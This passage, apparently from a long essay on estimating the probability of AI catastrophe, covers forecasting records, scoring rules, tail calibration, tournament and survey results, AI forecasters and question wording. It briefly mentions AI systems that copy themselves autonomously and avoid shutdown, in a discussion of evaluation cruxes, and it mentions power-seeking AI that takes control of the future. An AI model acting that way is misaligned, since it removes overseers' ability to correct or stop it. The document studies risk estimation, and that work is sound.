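Only the questions below 1% are then left to compare. Call the floor ε (here 0.01) and the true probability p. If the event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − p on G in logarithmic score. If it does happen, F loses ln(ε/p). Averaged over all questions, including the 99% on which they tie, F's lead has a mean of about ε²/4 and a variance of about ε²/4, or 0.000025 in both cases. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

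N ≈ 1.645² × variance / mean² = 2.71 × 0.000025 / 0.000025² ≈ 110,000

For the Brier score, the mean is ε³/3 and the variance is ε⁴/3, which gives about 81,000 questions. If all the questions have true probabilities below 1%, so none produce ties, the numbers fall by another factor of 100.

| What F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
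| The same questions | about 110,000 | about 81,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

The lower two rows use a bell-curve approximation, which is slightly too optimistic but gives the right order of magnitude. A thousand questions is a lot, but not unreasonable for an insurer or a weather service.

An even simpler check on one forecaster is to count how many of the predicted events happen. If someone gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each, and those forecasts are right, about three should happen. The probability that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the true chance were 0.1%, that probability would be 74%. Seeing none happen would therefore be good evidence that the forecaster exaggerates small risks. Counting can also show that forecasts are too low. If a forecaster correctly gave each of the 300 events a 0.1% chance,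 the probability of two or more happening would be less than 4%, so seeing two or more would suggest the forecasts were too low.

The smaller the probabilities, the more events it takes to check a forecaster's record. Checking repeated forecasts of 0.1% takes about 3,000 events, and checking repeated forecasts of one in a million takes about three million. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a record can't distinguish a forecaster who says one in a million from one who says one in ten million. But they are wrong that it can't show when someone's 1% forecasts are far too high.

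The main difficulty is finding 300 independent events. For example, 300 AI companies might each have a 1% chance of a disaster this year, but only because there is a 1% chance that a flaw in software they all use will ruin every one of them. There would then be a 99% chance of no disasters, even though 1% was the right forecast for every company. A hundred years of such forecasts would provide closer to 100 independent observations than 30,000. This problem is acute for questions about AI catastrophe, because most of them depend on the same few uncertainties about how capable AI becomes and whether people can control it.

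The events also have to be similar enough for skill at forecasting one to carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record would not justify preparing for a landing. A record on 300 rare bankruptcies would be more relevant to AI than a record on elections, because it would at least show that the forecaster can tell 1% from 0.1%, but it would not show whether the forecaster understands AI.

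### Calibration in the tail

Statisticians who work on extreme weather also need to judge forecasts of very rare events, and they have found that scoring rules are a poor way to do it. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a 2019 result by Brehmer and Strokorb that no proper scoring rule can separate the true distribution of outcomes from a forecast with the wrong tail. Roughly, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the extremes and still have an average score as close as you like to a perfect forecaster's. Allen and colleagues prove that using several scoring rules together doesn't help, and they propose a different test called *tail calibration*.

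It applies to forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall, where the forecaster gives a whole distribution of possible amounts. Choose a high threshold t, for example 100 millimetres, and look only at what happens above it. A tail-calibrated forecast has to be right about how often the rain exceeds t, and about how far it goes above t when it does. In symbols, if Y is the actual amount and F(t) is the forecast probability of t or less, the condition on *occurrence* is:

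P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1

The ratio divides how often the threshold is exceeded by the average forecast probability of exceeding it. Suppose that over 10,000 days the forecast probabilities of more than 100 millimetres of rain add up to 40. If it rains that much on about 40 days, the forecasts pass at this threshold. If it rains that much on only four, they overstate the risk tenfold.

The condition on *severity* is:

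P(Z ≤ u | Y > t) → u, for every u between 0 and 1

Here Z is the probability, according to the forecast, that a day above the threshold would have a smaller excess than the one observed. If the forecasts are right about severity, the values of Z are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about ten of the 40 very wet days should fall in each quarter of that range. If most are above 0.75, the storms are worse than the forecasts implied.

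The arrows mean that both conditions must hold as t approaches the largest possible outcome. Neither condition implies the other. Someone whose probabilities for all extreme amounts are ten times too high can still be right about severity, because the relative chances of 110 and 150 millimetres are correct. Allen and colleagues also construct a forecaster who is right on average about how often extremes occur but doesn't know when they are coming. This forecaster badly underestimates the size of the extremes, because the forecasts on those days are the same as usual.

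The paper also defines a stricter version, in which the conditions must hold separately within each group of identical forecasts. It detects forecasters whose errors cancel out, such as someone who is much too alarmed half the time and much too relaxed the other half. Passing the ordinary tests of calibration does not, in general, guarantee passing either version in the tail, so someone could be well calibrated on everyday questions and still be wrong about disasters.

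Allen and colleagues test the method on European rainfall forecasts, which can be checked against plenty of observations. Someone forecasting AI accidents could take the same test by predicting the losses each year and checking the predictions against rising thresholds. This would show whether the forecasts are reliable at thresholds that some accidents have crossed. There would still be no observations for a threshold like 10% of humanity, so a forecast at that level would depend on the trend from smaller accidents continuing.

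### What the XPT participants got right

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the results for the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. These questions cover AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology.

Almost everyone underestimated AI. FRI compared the probabilities that participants had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students:

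| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results were not independent, because language models improved much faster than expected and this one surprise affected all four questions. If they had been independent, their joint probability would have been about 1 in 32,000 according to the superforecasters and 1 in 500 according to the experts. The experts' figure is 65 times higher, which would count heavily against the superforecasters. Given the shared cause, it is fair to count the results as something between one bad miss and four.

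On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, but the same pattern would appear if experts were simply more optimistic about their own technologies.

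Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On questions like these, a rule that never predicts anything dramatic will look good for a long time, until a dramatic event happens.

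Most importantly for p(doom), accuracy on the 38 questions was not related to participants' views on long-term risk. FRI divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. If the most accurate quarter had been much more or much less worried than everyone else, that would have been some reason to side with them. Without such a difference, the record gives no reason to prefer either the median AI expert's 3% or the median superforecaster's 0.38%. But the test was weak, because 38 questions, many of them related, give only a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes a real correlation look smaller than it is.

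### Why missing AI progress is not the same as missing the risk

The superforecasters underestimated AI, and this removed one of their reasons for optimism, because some of them had expected advanced AI to be a long way off. But it does not prove that they underestimated the danger, which also depends on what happens once advanced AI exists. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 40% chance of superhuman AI by 2100 and a 1% chance that it would then cause extinction. Her overall estimate was 0.4%. If she now considers superhuman AI 95% likely, her estimate rises to 0.95%. To get near 20%, she would have to raise the 1%, and an AI's high score on a mathematics test gives her little reason to do so.

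Faster progress could also raise that figure by leaving less time for safety research and regulation. This argument is reasonable, but it is about how well people respond to AI, which none of the four AI results measured.

The misses have continued since 2025. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. For example, in the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize) that year. He adds that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. Even if they do, a forecaster who always expects AI advances too late should probably move her whole schedule forward, including any catastrophe on it, but this doesn't tell her how likely the catastrophe is.

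The next large batch of XPT questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Someone who started out trusting both groups equally, and judged them on this question alone, should put 90% of their trust in the experts if Bostrom says so and 52% in the superforecasters if he doesn't. A "no" would therefore be very weak evidence about which group to trust, and even a "yes" would mainly show that the experts were better at predicting when AI would advance.

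### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The XPT's bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts are an example of *reciprocal scoring*. If a participant predicts that the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI will be 2% and it turns out to be 0.38%, the organisers can score the error as soon as the tournament ends.

The method works if the truth is the best guide to other people's answers. For example, two groups of careful forecasters who can't communicate with each other might estimate how many deaths a lockdown would prevent, with each group paid for matching the other's median. If both expect the other to study the evidence properly, each does best by studying it too. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, researchers have tried this on subjects including the effects of Covid-19 policies and found the forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring.

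The case for rewarding forecasters who correctly predict the median forecast of others relies on two assumptions. Extra effort has to bring forecasters closer to the truth, and they must have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Both are plausible for lockdowns, where there were infection figures to study. There is much less evidence about AI extinction, so a participant may learn more by asking what kind of people the other forecasters are. Someone who privately believes the risk is 15% but knows that superforecasters tend to give low numbers will predict a low median and earn the bonus for understanding superforecasters, whether or not they understand AI.

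Reciprocal scoring makes it possible to score forecasters without waiting for the outcome, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all share. If every forecaster wrongly assumes that AI will develop slowly, whoever best predicts the group's overly low estimate gets the best score. The same would happen in a group that was far too alarmed.

### The adversarial collaboration

Another approach is to ask people who disagree what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project that FRI ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI, recruited through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The researchers looked for people who disagreed strongly,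 so the results don't show how common either view is.

They asked about the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The project's headline figures are the final ones, but Lohn used the starting ones when he showed how two groups might agree on part of the evidence.

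The small movement was not necessarily due to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The two groups understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

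The participants then searched for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their estimates as much as possible. The idea is easiest to see with numbers. FRI gives two examples of what a relatively informative crux would look like:

| | Estimate now | Chance that the answer is yes | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
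| Sceptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

The possible new estimates, weighted by probability, must average to the current one. For the sceptic, 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is about 1%. If she expected the answer to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it beforehand. A crux can still bring two people's estimates closer, because the answer will surprise at least one of them. But even the answer that worried this sceptic most would raise her estimate to only 3.37%, still far below the concerned participant's starting estimate.

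One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants on this measure, the answer would be expected to reduce their disagreement by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics would take a positive finding seriously because they distrusted theoretical arguments but were willing to learn from demonstrations. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without such abilities appearing.

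The two groups disagreed much less about the economic effects of AI and many of its capabilities. Both thought it likely that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant work involving thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. This is the clearest evidence that someone can expect very powerful AI and still give a low p(doom). If the sceptics learned that such AI was coming much sooner than they thought, they would not necessarily move far towards 20%.

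Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. So much of their disagreement was about timing, and a question with a 2100 deadline made them look more opposed than they were. The sceptics also didn't regard their low figures as reassuring, and one remarked, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

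Another informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is mostly because people would assume their peers had learned something important. It also means a whole group could drift in one direction because its members were reacting to each other's views.

FRI has since looked for better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 new questions, arranged so that the answer to each changes the probabilities of what might come next. Better questions could make a future record more useful, but a 5% reduction in the gap is discouraging. Most of the disagreement between people like the 22 discussed earlier may remain even after 2030.

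### AI forecasters and a ladder of disasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began publishing forecasts made by AI models, in a project called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that the project uses the four eligible models, at most one per family, that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The first four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. According to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. FRI repeats this every week and publishes the median of the four forecasts.

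The largest event is a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. FRI had asked its panel of human experts a similar question in May and June 2026:

| Deadline | AI-caused catastrophe, AI models | AI-caused catastrophe, human experts | Catastrophe from any cause, AI models | Catastrophe from any cause, human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
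| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

Harford gave the models' figure for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, but FRI's launch post gives a median of 6%. The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two must have averaged about 6%, so Opus 5 was well below the other three. The agreement among those three is weak evidence that they are right, because all four models come from just two companies and have access to the same published estimates, possibly including one another's.

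FRI takes the models seriously because in July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting accuracy. This is a real achievement, but like a human record, it shows only that the model can forecast the kinds of events included in the test. Alexander considers it an open question how far this success extends to less traditional kinds of forecasting.

AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. In September 2026, the median prediction was that the best model would score 176 on the capabilities index in March 2027. When each forecasting model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

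When FRI tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions like these than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought the models were still behind the best human forecasters. A conditional forecast, whether from a human or a machine, also doesn't show that the condition causes the outcome. Voters may elect the opposition because the economy is bad, so a bad economy may follow the election without the new government having caused it. Similarly, a high capabilities score could accompany higher risk because both result from a reckless race between companies. Slowing down one model would then reduce the risk by less than the factor of 1.42 suggests.

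The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study how well forecasters predict the effects of a change. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again many times to find out what the change caused. They can then compare the result with the forecast. Nobody can replay the real world this way, but a model that confuses correlation with causation even in Freeciv would be a poor guide to AI policy.

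AIRO's thresholds range from smaller disasters to larger ones. People can check the forecasts for the lower thresholds long before 2050. The results would be a start on the kind of test that Allen and colleagues propose, because they would show whether the forecasts get worse as the threshold rises.

A disaster can reach a rung through deaths, illness or economic damage, and FRI treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion. A cyberattack that cost $220 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as much as an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. This is a sensible way to add up harm, but it complicates any inference about extinction, because the two disasters provide very different evidence of how AI might kill people. The rungs are also far apart. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity is about 8,000 times as deadly as one that kills 100,000 people, so even an excellent record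 on the lower rungs would leave most of the range untested.

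## How people judge small probabilities, and how wording changes the answer

We can't yet tell from forecasting records whether 5% or 0.4% is closer to the truth, but people asked for the probability of a rare event usually answer too high. In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) cite teenagers who put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6%, when the real figure was 0.04%, and Americans who thought a smoker had a 38% chance of getting lung cancer, when the true figure is between 6% and 13%. But when people choose between options they know from experience, they often behave as if rare events were even rarer than they are.

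### Estimating a risk and acting on it

Barron and Yechiam found both tendencies in the same people. They had 24 students at the Technion in Israel choose between two unmarked buttons 100 times. One button always deducted 3 points. The other deducted 20 points with a probability of 15% and otherwise nothing, so it also deducted 3 points on average. The students knew none of this at the start, but after each choice they saw the result for both buttons. From round 51 they also estimated the chance that the risky button would deduct 20 points next time.

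The students' average estimate of the chance of a loss was 27%, although the losses they had seen so far implied about 16%. Anyone who believed the 27% should have expected to lose 5.4 points a round by pressing the risky button and avoided it, but the students pressed it in 80% of those rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the chance of a loss but chose as if it were lower than it was, and none did the reverse.

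Reliance on the last few rounds explains the students' choices better than a liking for gambling when facing losses. An earlier experiment by Barron and Erev counts against the gambling explanation. When people chose between losing 9 points for certain and a 90% chance of losing 10, the rare event was losing nothing, and they took the gamble only 37% of the time. In the students' experiment, five rounds in a row contain no 20-point loss about 44% of the time, and during such a run the risky button seems safe. If the loss had a probability of 0.1%, five rounds would contain none 99.5% of the time.

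Over the whole game, the students chose the risky button 56% of the time straight after a 20-point loss, compared with 77% otherwise. Yet they thought another loss was less likely just after one had happened (18% against 28%). Barron and Yechiam report a similar pattern after suicide bombings, when people believed the risk had fallen but behaved more cautiously. A survey taken after an AI accident could therefore be a poor guide to how people will act.

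### Reading about a risk

People who read the odds, instead of learning them by trial and error, tend to give rare events too much weight. *Prospect theory*, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes such choices. In their 1992 version, people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight w(p) instead of its probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

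Kahneman and Tversky estimated γ at 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a loss, 0.01^0.69 is about 0.042 and 0.99^0.69 is about 0.993, so:

w(0.01) = 0.042 / 1.035^(1/0.69) ≈ 0.04

A typical participant gives a weight of 4% to a 1% chance of a loss. This is a milder form of Ben's mistake with the flood insurance. People underweight high probabilities, giving a 90% chance a weight of about 77%.

Using this formula to correct a p(doom) would be wrong. A researcher who answers 5% has stated a probability, and the corresponding weight of 11% describes how strongly the researcher might react to it. But errors in estimating a probability and in weighting it can compound. Someone who mistakes a 0.1% risk for a 1% risk, and then gives it a weight of 4%, reacts forty times too strongly.

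Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so people know about it only from descriptions, and those who take the descriptions seriously will probably overweight the risk. But many people also use AI every day without harm, and that kind of experience led the students to press the risky button. The same person could plausibly tell a survey that the risk is 10% and go on living as if it were zero. In a post written jointly with the Forecasting Research Institute about its research plans, Morris expects that people mostly treat rare events in general as impossible, but exaggerate them once someone asks. If so, some of the worry that a p(doom) survey measures comes from asking the question.

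Fear is not the only possible cause of high answers. An estimate of 0.1% can't be too low by more than 0.1 percentage points, but it can be too high by almost 100, so careless mistakes push the average up. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains several biases with a model of this kind, in which people estimate a probability by recalling past cases and misread each case with a small probability d:

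average estimate = (1 − 2d)p + d

One model of probability judgment assumes that people sometimes misremember whether an event happened. If the event's true probability is 0.1% and the chance of misremembering is 1%, the average estimate is about 1.1%, or eleven times the true probability. The model suits events that people can remember, such as rain and wind. Because there are no past human extinctions to misremember, it can suggest only the direction of the error in estimates of AI catastrophe.

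Some people say "50%" when they mean they have no idea. If a tenth of survey respondents did this and would otherwise have answered 5%, the mean would rise by 4.5 percentage points, while the median might not move. This is a reason to trust the AI Impacts medians more than the means.

### Percentages and odds

The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates as a comparison group from the public. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave median answers of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organisers first showed respondents from the same sample ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10,000,000 for a newborn becoming a US president. Respondents then filled in X to give a "1-in-X" chance of each risk.

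The median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

The lower answers are hardly better. Rowe and Beard's asteroid example was a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction each year, or about 1 in 130,000 by 2100. The public's new figure for extinction from *all* causes was more than a hundred times lower than that asteroid risk alone. The most likely explanation is that most respondents thought extinction was possible but very unlikely, had no particular probability in mind, and looked for a number that sounded right.

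The probability that sounds right to people depends on its format. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people find a risk of "1 in 20" more worrying than one of "5%". Someone who is happy to call extinction a 0.1% risk might therefore feel that 1 in 1,000 is too high, and keep adding zeros to the denominator. The examples may have mattered even more. Death by lightning is a familiar example of bad luck, and anyone who considers extinction less likely than that has to give a probability below 1 in 300,000.

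The follow-up changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show how much each contributed. To find out, researchers could give one group the same examples written as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and ask another group for 1-in-X answers after everyday examples such as rolling a six. The percentage format didn't rule out small answers, since the public's median for extinction by AI before 2030 was 0.001%.

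The size of the effect surprised the organisers. One FRI employee, speaking personally, thought it would be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the tournament didn't ask either group the 1-in-X question. Even a smaller effect could nearly erase the two groups' disagreement about AI. If the format lowered the AI experts' 3% by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of 1,000, their estimates would be about 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 260,000.

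There is direct evidence that wording affects the dates AI researchers predict. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), based on the first AI Impacts survey, compared two kinds of question. Some respondents gave the probability that an event would happen by a certain year, and others gave the year by which that probability would reach a certain level. Both questions should lead to the same forecast, but the results differed for every event in the survey.

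The 2023 survey showed a larger discrepancy. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. But when the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. Wording evidently affects AI experts' answers too, though these questions were about dates, not tiny probabilities.

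In September 2024, Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said, "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" (Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Morris says FRI plans to pay top forecasters to judge very small probabilities and then check whether their answers contradict each other. It also wants to test them in simulated worlds like Freeciv. Another idea is to ask only for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. Comparisons are easier to make than numerical estimates, but the public survey suggests that choosing lightning could lower people's answers.

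### Listing the ways it could happen

In a study Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, Stanford students put the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when they judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. Splitting an event into its parts like this is called *unpacking*. It reminds people of possibilities they would otherwise have overlooked and makes each one easier to imagine.

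Another explanation comes from the misreading model, in which each judgement of a rare event is too high by roughly d, so the sum of five judgements is too high by roughly 5d.

Unpacking is most likely to matter for questions that list routes to disaster. If a survey asks about extinction by AI "through an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war, a loss of control or in any other way", people will probably give higher answers than if it just asks about extinction by AI. The higher answer may be better, because someone who had forgotten about pandemics should raise their estimate. But Steven Sloman and his colleagues later found that listing unusual examples can make an event seem *less* likely, perhaps by distracting people from common ones. A question that mentioned only paperclip maximisers might lower the answers.

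Listing the ways in which people could *survive* should also lower the estimates. The XPT's sceptics did this when they wrote about the Sahara, uncontacted tribes and remote islands. Their arguments may be good, but they could be persuasive partly because the list is long.

The extinction questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey show how much wording can matter to AI researchers:

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
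|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 9.0% |

Each respondent saw only one of the first three questions. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third probability can't be higher than the first, but the median answer to the third question was twice as high. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. People favour round numbers, so the medians probably exaggerate the difference. The means differ by only about a fifth. The 100-year limit had little effect on the answers, which suggests either that respondents expect any catastrophe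 to happen within that time or that they mostly ignored the deadline.

The fourth question has the lowest mean. It should have the highest, because respondents were told to assume that human-level AI exists, and because an outcome can be extremely bad without causing human extinction. The answer format may explain this. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen have found that people who are unsure tend to spread probability evenly over the categories they are given. With five categories, this pulls answers towards 20%, while a yes-or-no question pulls them towards 50%.

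### Twenty-four risks rated separately

The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 risks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. This was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after reading the other participants' anonymous reasons. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030.

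The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new safeguards were added. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, followed by 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they overlapped completely, it could be as low as 21.5%. The organisers warn readers not to combine the figures, because they did not ask for the overall probability and the risks are probably related. For instance, an AI that helps to make a bioweapon could count under both of the top two risks.

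Unpacking should inflate the total in a case like this. The organisers could have checked by asking some of the experts about all AI catastrophes at once. An overall answer of, say, 30% would be hard to reconcile with the separate ratings unless the experts thought that most of the risks would occur together. The five-level scale may also have affected the ratings, because an expert with no idea what to expect could have put 20% on each level, and the two highest averages are close to 20%.

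The experts agreed quite well about typical harm, which most of them expected to be "substantial" (up to 99 casualties, or up to $100 million in losses). They disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially from misaligned AI and other dangers without precedents, and three rounds of reading each other's reasons didn't settle this. Some of the disagreement may have come from picturing different catastrophes rather than from different views about AI. One expert might have pictured a million deaths and another a $100 billion loss, which is far more likely. The organisers had set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after pilot testing because some AI risks already cost more than that every year.

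### Who turns up to answer

The survey by Kestin and Soares at a Harvard book event shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. Besides the extinction question, they asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Even before the talk, 93% of the 89 attendees in their analysis agreed. Two earlier polls used identical wording, and agreement was 70% among American voters in 2023 and about 40% among Harvard undergraduates who took part in a student survey in 2024. The gap must therefore come from who answered and when. AI made a lot of progress between the polls, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 40% to 93%.

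After the talk, the median estimate of the risk rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Among the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Soares had spent much of the hour arguing that AI could kill everyone, and some attendees may have felt they ought to be more worried. Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys, and those who left early may have been less impressed.

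Attendees also had to choose one of seven bands, whereas AI researchers could write any number. The lowest band was "under 5%", so the median superforecaster and someone who thought the risk was one in a billion would have chosen the same band. Four of the seven bands covered probabilities above 40%. People often assume that the middle of a scale is the normal answer, and the median before the talk fell in the middle band.

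### Asking the question well

A better question would state the event, the deadline and the policies that respondents should assume. For example:

*What is the probability that AI causes the death of at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period ending before 2050, if governments adopt no further laws on AI?*

Respondents should be able to give any answer from zero to 100% and see it in two formats, such as "0.5%, or 1 in 200". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends presenting risks in several formats, which should help here too. Examples should cover the whole range, from a coin toss to death by lightning. Researchers could then ask about separate causes of catastrophe and point out when those answers are inconsistent with the overall one. For example, someone who gives a 1% probability to a catastrophe of any kind and 2% to an AI-made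 pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity needs to change at least one answer.

Even a well-worded question can't give people knowledge they lack. But it is possible to work out roughly how far the known effects might move two typical answers, if they carried over in full:

| Effect | Measured on | 5% could become | 0.4% could become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a route, which doubled the median | AI researchers | 2.5% to 10% | 0.2% to 0.8% |
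| Unpacking, at the larger of Tversky and Koehler's two ratios (1.66) | Students | 3% to 8.3% | 0.24% to 0.66% |
| Odds instead of percentages, with rare examples | College graduates | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 150 million |

The first two effects are small compared with the differences between people. They also can't easily explain why the XPT's experts and superforecasters disagreed, because both groups answered the same question. The third effect could make either group's estimate almost meaningless, but only if it affects experts and superforecasters in much the same way as the public. AI Impacts could test this on researchers in its next survey by asking a randomly chosen group for odds. If that lowered their answers even tenfold, a hundred people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference.

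## Multiplying steps and averaging opinions

Even when people understand the question, they need a method for reaching a number. They often multiply the probabilities of separate steps or average several people's answers. The choice of method can change the result by a factor of ten while everyone's views about AI stay the same.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith worked out his 5% in April 2021, in the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith estimated the probability that people will build such systems by 2070 and permanently lose control of the future to them. He divided this outcome into six steps and estimated the probability of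 each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

Two other sets of answers are available for comparison. The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same steps to a group of superforecasters, and Carlsmith published their May 2023 medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Nate Soares gave his own quick figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

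| Step, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 85% |
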